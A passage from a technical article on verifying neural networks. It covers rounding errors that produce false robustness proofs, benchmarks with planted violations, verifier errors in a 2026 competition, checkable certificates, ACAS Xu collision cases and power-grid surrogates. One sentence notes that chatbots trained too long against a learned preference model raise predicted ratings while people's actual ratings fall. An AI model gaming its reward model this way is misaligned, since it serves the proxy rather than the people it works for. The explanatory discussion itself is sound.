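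Loose bounds gave some protection. CROWN, which bounds the output with straight lines, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still fool it with a network they designed, in which most ReLUs are always on. CROWN combines the layers of these ReLUs into one linear step, but when the network runs, it computes them one by one and rounds differently. Jia and Rinard set the last ReLU so that it barely stays off in CROWN's calculation, then found inputs that turned it on under all five methods.

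### Testing verifiers with hidden violations

A false proof is hard to notice if nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, no tool found a violation in a set of image transformers, and the verifier Marabou reported proving every property. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. The ACT tool's 200 proofs in 2026 were on the same benchmark.

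In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) address this with networks that contain known violations. They pick a random input near the edge of the allowed box and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training it to be right on every input that a gradient attack finds. Each new attack tends to undo earlier progress, so the training also reuses the attacks from the last 300 rounds. They then run much stronger attacks, with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discard every violation that these attacks find.

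The resulting benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden violations. In two networks examined more closely, changing a violating input by less than 0.001 per coordinate typically restored the right answer. The benchmark also includes ordinary inputs without a planted violation, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

For one set of nine violations, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly reported a proof that none existed when they split the problem by ReLUs. The cause was a bug in the library that both tools used to compute bounds. The library handled average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its average, as if the window always moved by its own width. Its bounds were therefore wrong for networks in which windows overlap or leave gaps. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. When two verifiers share code, their agreement is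 weak evidence that a result is correct.

The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 violations in three other networks. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver but don't know the exact cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither supported the transformers. A tool that gives no false proofs may still have bugs, because a verifier that runs out of time produces no result to check.

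The benchmark can also lose some of its value in a competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every property in that year's version had a violation. A developer who knew this could stop their tool from ever answering "proved". In 2026, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 properties, so the answers were mixed again.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

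Ladner and colleagues count the answers in the main track that were incorrect or lacked a valid witness:

| Tool | Such answers | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
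| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

The count includes both invalid witnesses and false proofs. Agate's developer blames its errors on a last-minute bug that made its witnesses invalid. An invalid witness wastes time, but anyone can detect it by running the network. A false proof is more dangerous because it may lead someone to use an unsafe network. SobolBox's two errors were probably false proofs, since it reports "no violation" based on a search.

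The count also leaves out any false proof for which no tool found a violation. α,β-CROWN's record is good, with one error found among more than 3,000 answers, but it could have made others that no tool detected.

### When does a witness count?

Rounding also affects witnesses, because the verifier that finds an input and the organisers who check it may compute slightly different outputs. Before 2026, the competition allowed for this with a tolerance on the input limits too, which enlarged the input set and so changed the problem. In the example network, a tolerance of 0.0001 would permit x1 = 1.0001, which gives an output of 2.0002 instead of the true maximum of 2. In a network whose output rises 1,000 times as fast as its input, the same tolerance could change the output by 0.1.

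The 2026 rules require exact inputs and allow a tolerance only on the output. The organisers ignore the output the tool reports and recompute it with a fixed version of standard software. If this output meets the condition exactly, the witness is correct and refutes any claimed proof. If it misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but other tools that claimed a proof keep their points.

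Suppose a tool must decide whether the example network can output 2.00005 or more. The correct answer is no, but the input (1, 0.5) gives 2, which is within the tolerance. A tool that submits this input gets full points, and so does a tool that proves the output stays below 2.00005. A tolerance on the output changes the threshold by the same small amount for every network, while the effect of a tolerance on the input depends on the network.

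Ladner and colleagues note that the rule makes the checks reproducible but can't settle every borderline case. The reference software also rounds, so it might classify the same witness differently on another computer.

### Rounding outwards

A verifier can avoid false bounds by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the three-digit example, each 1.004 becomes 1.01, so the bound is 2.02, which is slightly too wide but true, instead of the false 2.00. The rule must cover every step of the calculation, including the limits of each ReLU. PyRAT's developers say the tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. In the 2026 competition it ran on a machine with a graphics card, so this guarantee may not cover all its results there.

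If the network in use also rounds, the bounds must include its rounding errors as well as the verifier's. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard estimate limits the error to about n·2^−24 times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever order the products are added in. If 784 products have absolute values that add up to 10, the error is at most about 0.0005. For the ReLU with weights of 10^17, the corresponding limit is enormous even in 64-bit arithmetic, so the verifier would have to answer "unknown" to avoid a false claim.

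Such a limit doesn't cover every way of running a network. Winograd's method doesn't compute the sum directly, and some chips use numbers with only 16 bits. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover.

Computing with exact fractions would remove the verifier's rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard expect this to be too slow for large networks. The resulting bound would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which common software libraries don't provide.

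Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors can be corrected. If every unit's value is a multiple of s and every weight is a multiple of t, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of s·t. With s = t = 1/16, the possible sums are 1/256 apart. If the rounding error is less than half that gap, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum on any hardware. The verifier and the device then compute the same results, but developers have to train the network with these coarse numbers, and there is less research on making such networks robust.

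### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also write down its proof for a separate program to check. The checker doesn't have to search for anything, so it can be much shorter than the verifier and easier to get right. For the example network, this table is almost a complete proof that the output never exceeds 2:

| Part | Upper bound on the output | Limits that keep it at or below 2 |
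|---|---|---|
| First ReLU off | 1.5 − 0.5·x2 | x2 ≥ −1 |
| First on, second off | 0.5 + 0.5·x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 |
| First and second on | 0.5 + 1.5·x1 | x1 ≤ 1 |

The checker confirms that the three parts cover every case, that the straight lines behind each formula lie above the ReLUs, and that the arithmetic is correct. It can do this in exact fractions. How the verifier chose its splits doesn't matter. A bug in the verifier can cause the checker to reject a proof, but not to accept a false one.

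The main drawback is the size of the proof, which grows with the number of parts. If the search for a single property of a single image ends with 50,000 parts, and each part needs one multiplier for each of 4,804 ReLUs, the proof contains 240 million numbers, or about two gigabytes at 64 bits each.

Developers also have to change a verifier so that it records the steps behind its results. Zhou and colleagues point out that each existing proof-producing method works with only one verifier, so these methods can't test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

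Even a checked proof applies only to the network and property in the file. It doesn't cover rounding on the device that runs the network unless the proof accounts for it, and it doesn't establish that the written property matches the intended one.

### Certificates for secret networks

A company may want to prove a bound on its network's output without revealing the weights. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces others that a calculation is correct without showing them its secret inputs.

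These methods work with whole numbers in a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. Programs therefore represent fractions as whole multiples of a small unit, which usually loses more precision than floating-point arithmetic. If the unit is 0.001, the product 0.015 × 0.03 = 0.00045 rounds to 0. A sum of 1,000 such products should be 0.45, but rounding each one first gives 0. Rounding each product up gives 1, which is a valid upper bound but a loose one. Adding the exact products and rounding only once gives 0.45.

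*Azkaban* (2026) points out that earlier zero-knowledge systems for certifying networks did not account for such errors. Those systems can correctly prove that a program carried out its calculation even though the resulting bound is false. The paper's new system uses interval arithmetic that remains sound in a finite field, with special methods for division and for sums of products. It can certify that small input changes don't alter a classification, and its developers believe it is the first zero-knowledge system to do so.

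Even with sound arithmetic, the system proved individual fairness, meaning that the network treats similar people similarly, up to 100 times faster than the best earlier system, and it handled much larger networks. But interval bounds are often very loose on deep networks, so the system will fail to certify many true properties.

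## What do the extremes tell us about the system that uses the network?

To learn something about an aircraft or a power grid from a network's output range, we also need to know how wrong the network can be and which inputs occur in use. Suppose a network f predicts a quantity g, its output range over the input set is [ℓ, u], and its error is at most e on every input in the set. Then g lies between ℓ − e and u + e on that set. An error limit e that holds for every input is hard to get, and a small average error on test data doesn't provide one.

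### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its original design was a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. A score estimates how bad an advisory would be, so the system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

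Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that these networks should have. Four of them show how differently the results can bear on safety:

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow intruder at least 55,948 feet away, own aircraft fast | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | As for property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
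| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | Proved for 42 networks |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | Advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the one network tested |

Property 1 limits a single output, so the largest value of that output shows whether the property holds. The others compare scores. For the first four properties, Strong and colleagues maximised the score of the expected advisory minus the score of a wrong one. If the maximum is positive, some input gives the wrong advisory a lower, and so better, score. If it is negative, its size is the smallest margin by which the expected advisory beats the wrong one.

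The violations of property 2 were harmless. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and Katz and colleagues tested this property only on networks for which that advisory was a turn. A high score for "clear of conflict" was therefore acceptable even when the intruder was distant. The violation of property 8 was a real error, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to copy. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

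Finding one violation also doesn't show how common violations are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 networks violate property 2, and it counts violating inputs instead of looking for just one. With inputs rounded to three decimals, it finds at least 23,547 violating inputs for a single network. This count doesn't give the probability of a violation in use, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the input set.

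The proofs of property 3 do not show that the aircraft will stay safely apart. The property covers situations where both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more, so they approach each other at over 1,900 feet per second. From 1,800 feet apart, they come within 500 feet of each other in about 0.7 seconds. The strongest turn is 3 degrees per second, which moves the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet in that time. If the two are at the same altitude, the network's advice is correct but comes too late to keep them 500 feet apart.

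### Controllers that act repeatedly

To find out whether aircraft collide, we have to follow the whole encounter, because the network's advice changes the aircraft's position, which changes the next input. Researchers call this a closed loop.

One way to analyse the system is to compute the range of the controller's output, use it to compute a range for the next state, and repeat. The resulting ranges can be far too wide. Suppose a state x starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −0.5·x, and the next state is x + u. The state halves at every step, so after ten steps it is within 0.001 of zero. But if we keep only the ranges, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and x + u appears to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the bound has grown to about 58, because at each step we ignore that u depends on x.

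Dutta and colleagues avoid this by joining copies of the controller and the system it controls into one long network, then computing that network's output range. Their example has three state variables. They started from a small box of states, with the first variable between 0.3 and 0.35, and computed sets of reachable states until one fitted inside a target box of ±0.05 around zero.

The equations of motion in this example contain cubes, which a ReLU network can't represent exactly, so Dutta and colleagues trained a network with 300 ReLUs to approximate them. The sets they computed therefore describe the approximation rather than the original equations. They plotted many simulated trajectories over the sets, but this checks only a sample and doesn't bound the error.

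A small error in each step can stay small or grow, depending on the system. Suppose the imitation is wrong by up to 0.01 per step. If the system halves any deviation at each step, the total error never exceeds 0.02. If it enlarges deviations by 20% per step, the total can reach 0.26 after ten steps and 11.8 after thirty.

The definition that Akinwande and colleagues use has a place for such errors. The next state is

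x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ,

where F describes how the system moves by itself, u is the controller, B describes the controller's effect, and δ is the length of a time step. The disturbance ε can take any value in a chosen set, and the system is safe only if every possible sequence of disturbances is safe. If someone can show that the real system never differs from the equations by more than the chosen set allows, a proof of safety for the model also covers the real system.

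*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had proved that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions from every starting position. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof and found collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

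Their method works backwards from every possible near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. It computes which states one second earlier could have led there, given the advisory the networks would have issued. If repeating this step leads back to a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the networks have failed to prevent a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, the method rounds positions, speeds and headings before they enter the networks.

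With coarse rounding, there were 1,267,200 groups of collision states to check. The method usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the starting states with the original networks and without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft had already left the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

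Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next assumed that the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They then proved the rounded system safe, which took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. This proof doesn't cover the original networks, for which they found a collision just below this speed range, at 964 feet per second. However, a manufacturer could install the rounding step along with the networks. The proof checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so a proof for continuous time would need extra margins.

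Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft were at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and the vertical gap was closing, they found about one collision per 21 million encounters. The fastest aircraft to collide in 150 million same-altitude simulations flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

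These simulations drew encounters evenly from the whole operating range, so their collision rates don't estimate real accident rates either. An earlier study, which sampled realistic manoeuvres and included sensor noise, estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000 encounters. Such studies measure how much a system reduces the total number of collisions, but a system that reduces the total can still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

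### Power grids

Grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost, without overloading generators or lines. This problem is called optimal power flow. Solving it for thousands of scenarios is slow, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution from the demand at each point of the grid. The extreme of interest is the largest amount by which the network's predicted settings could violate a physical limit.

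Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, computed this for a simplified, linear version of the problem. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They used a mixed-integer program to search for the worst input to networks with three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. The table compares the worst violation found this way with the worst among 100,000 sampled inputs, for three of the seven grids. Each figure is an average over five networks. A bus is a connection point in the grid.

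| Grid | Generators: worst in samples | Generators: worst found by the program | Lines: worst in samples | Lines: worst found by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 300 buses | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

The 997.8 megawatts are almost a quarter of the 118-bus grid's maximum total load. In about half of the networks, the worst generator violation was at the one generator whose output the network doesn't predict. This generator has to make up the difference between the predicted generation and the load, so the errors in all the predictions add up there.

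Venzke and colleagues' results may not be exact, although they describe them that way. To make the program faster, they fixed more than half of the ReLUs as always on or always off because those ReLUs never switched in the data. If one of them does switch at some other input, the program either excludes that input or computes the wrong output for it. The true worst case could then be larger than the one reported, so the zero for the 57-bus grid's lines is not quite proven.

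The study also measures the error e from the start of this section. The correct solution of the simplified problem satisfies known equations and inequalities, so the program can include them and maximise the difference between the network's prediction and the correct solution. For the 118-bus grid, the average error was 0.31% of a generator's operating range. The largest error in the data was 35%, but the largest the program found was 266%, so the network can assign a generator far more or less power than it can produce. These figures give the error only relative to the simplified equations, which assume constant voltages.

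The worst inputs may never occur. Real loads tend to rise and fall together, but the input set includes cases where one load is at 60% while its neighbour is at 100%. A limit proved for the whole set also holds for the realistic combinations in it, though it may be much too pessimistic. It doesn't cover days when some load exceeds its assumed maximum.

Training can reduce the worst case. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), penalising violations of the generator limits during training lowered the worst such violation by at least 25%. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues used the full equations for alternating current, on grids of up to 793 buses. During training, they computed CROWN bounds on the violations over the whole input set and penalised these bounds.

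For the 57-bus grid, this training made it possible to prove that no line is ever overloaded, at least according to the voltages that the network predicts. For the 793-bus grid, the proved upper bound on voltage violations fell from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times, but the worst violation found in 5,000 test cases rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The verifier ran under a time limit, so the true worst case for the first network could be anywhere between 0.01 and 53. The training therefore made the network easier to bound, but we can't tell from these results whether it made the network safer.

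What the bound describes also depends on what the network predicts. Giraud and colleagues compared two designs. In one, the network predicts generator settings, and a conventional solver computes the resulting voltages and flows. These are physically consistent, but the verifier can't compute bounds through the solver. In the other, the network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas give everything else, so a verifier can bound all the quantities. But the predicted voltages don't quite fit the actual demand. For the specially trained 793-bus network, the loads they imply are off by about 15% on average. The proved bound applies to these predicted voltages, and the real grid's voltages would be different.

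Some outputs need no proof. Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can cut off a generator setting at its limit. Nobody can do this with voltages or line flows, because they follow from the settings and the laws of physics.

### Searching a learned model for the best design

Engineers also train networks, called surrogates, to predict how well a design will perform, because a prediction takes much less time than a simulation or an experiment. They then search for the design with the best predicted performance, so they want the input that gives the extreme output. The search tends to pick designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

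Suppose there are four designs, and the surrogate's errors average zero:

| Design | True performance | Error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 8 | +2 | 10 |
| D | 7 | −1 | 6 |

The search picks C, which has the largest positive error. The engineer expects 10 and gets 8, although A would have given 10.

Even if each prediction is right on average, the highest one is on average at least as high as the chosen design's true performance, and usually higher. This is because the highest prediction is at least as high as the prediction for the truly best design, which on average equals that design's true performance, and the chosen design can't perform better than the best one. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. If all designs are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the highest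 prediction is too high by about 1.5 on average with ten designs and about 3.2 with a thousand.

A box of inputs contains infinitely many candidate designs, and some may be far from any training data. Suppose a design x between 0 and 1 has true performance x − x², but the data only cover x from 0 to 0.4. The network 0.6·ReLU(x) fits those data to within 0.04. Its maximum over the whole interval is 0.6, at x = 1, where the true performance is 0. The best design is x = 0.5, with a true performance of 0.25. A verifier could prove that 0.6 is the network's maximum, but the proof wouldn't help the engineer find a good design. A weaker search that started at 0 and stopped halfway across the interval would have found a better one.

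Venzke and colleagues found a similar pattern in power-grid networks, with the worst cases at the edges of the training range. When they kept each load at least 8 percentage points away from both ends of that range, all the worst-case figures for three grids fell below 20% of their original values. These were searches for errors rather than good designs, but a design search that benefits from errors is likely to end up in the same places.

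Reinforcement learning has the same problem when a program picks the action with the highest estimated reward, as in the early work by De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder. So does training chatbots against a learned model of what people like. If this training goes on too long, the predicted ratings can keep rising while people's actual ratings fall.

The simplest remedy is to search only near the data. In the example, limiting x to between 0 and 0.4 gives the design x = 0.4, where the prediction and the true performance are both 0.24. But if the data had stopped at 0.2, the same rule would have given a design with a performance of only 0.16. "Near the data" is also hard to define when there are many inputs, because a combination of inputs can be unlike anything in the data even when each input is within its usual range.

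Another remedy is to penalise uncertainty by training several networks on the same data and subtracting a multiple of their disagreement from the average prediction. But the networks can agree and still be wrong. In the example, 0.55·x and 0.65·x both fit the data to within about 0.05. At x = 1 they differ by only 0.1, while their average is wrong by 0.6. If we subtract k times their difference, the search maximises (0.6 − 0.1·k)·x. It picks x = 1 for any k below 6 and x = 0 for any k above 6, and the actual performance is 0 at both points.

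If the surrogate's error is proved to be at most e everywhere on the input set, the chosen design's true performance is within 2e of the best design's. The chosen design can perform at most e worse than predicted, and the best design at most e better than predicted, while the chosen design's prediction is at least as high as the best design's. In the example, e is 0.04 for x up to 0.4, so the design found there is within 0.08 of the best in that range. Such a limit is available when the true function is a known formula, as in the simplified grid problem, but rarely when the data come from experiments.

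Engineers usually test the chosen design, add the result to the data, retrain the network and search again. One simulation at x = 1 would have revealed the error in the example. Each test shows how one design truly performs, but it doesn't rule out a better one.
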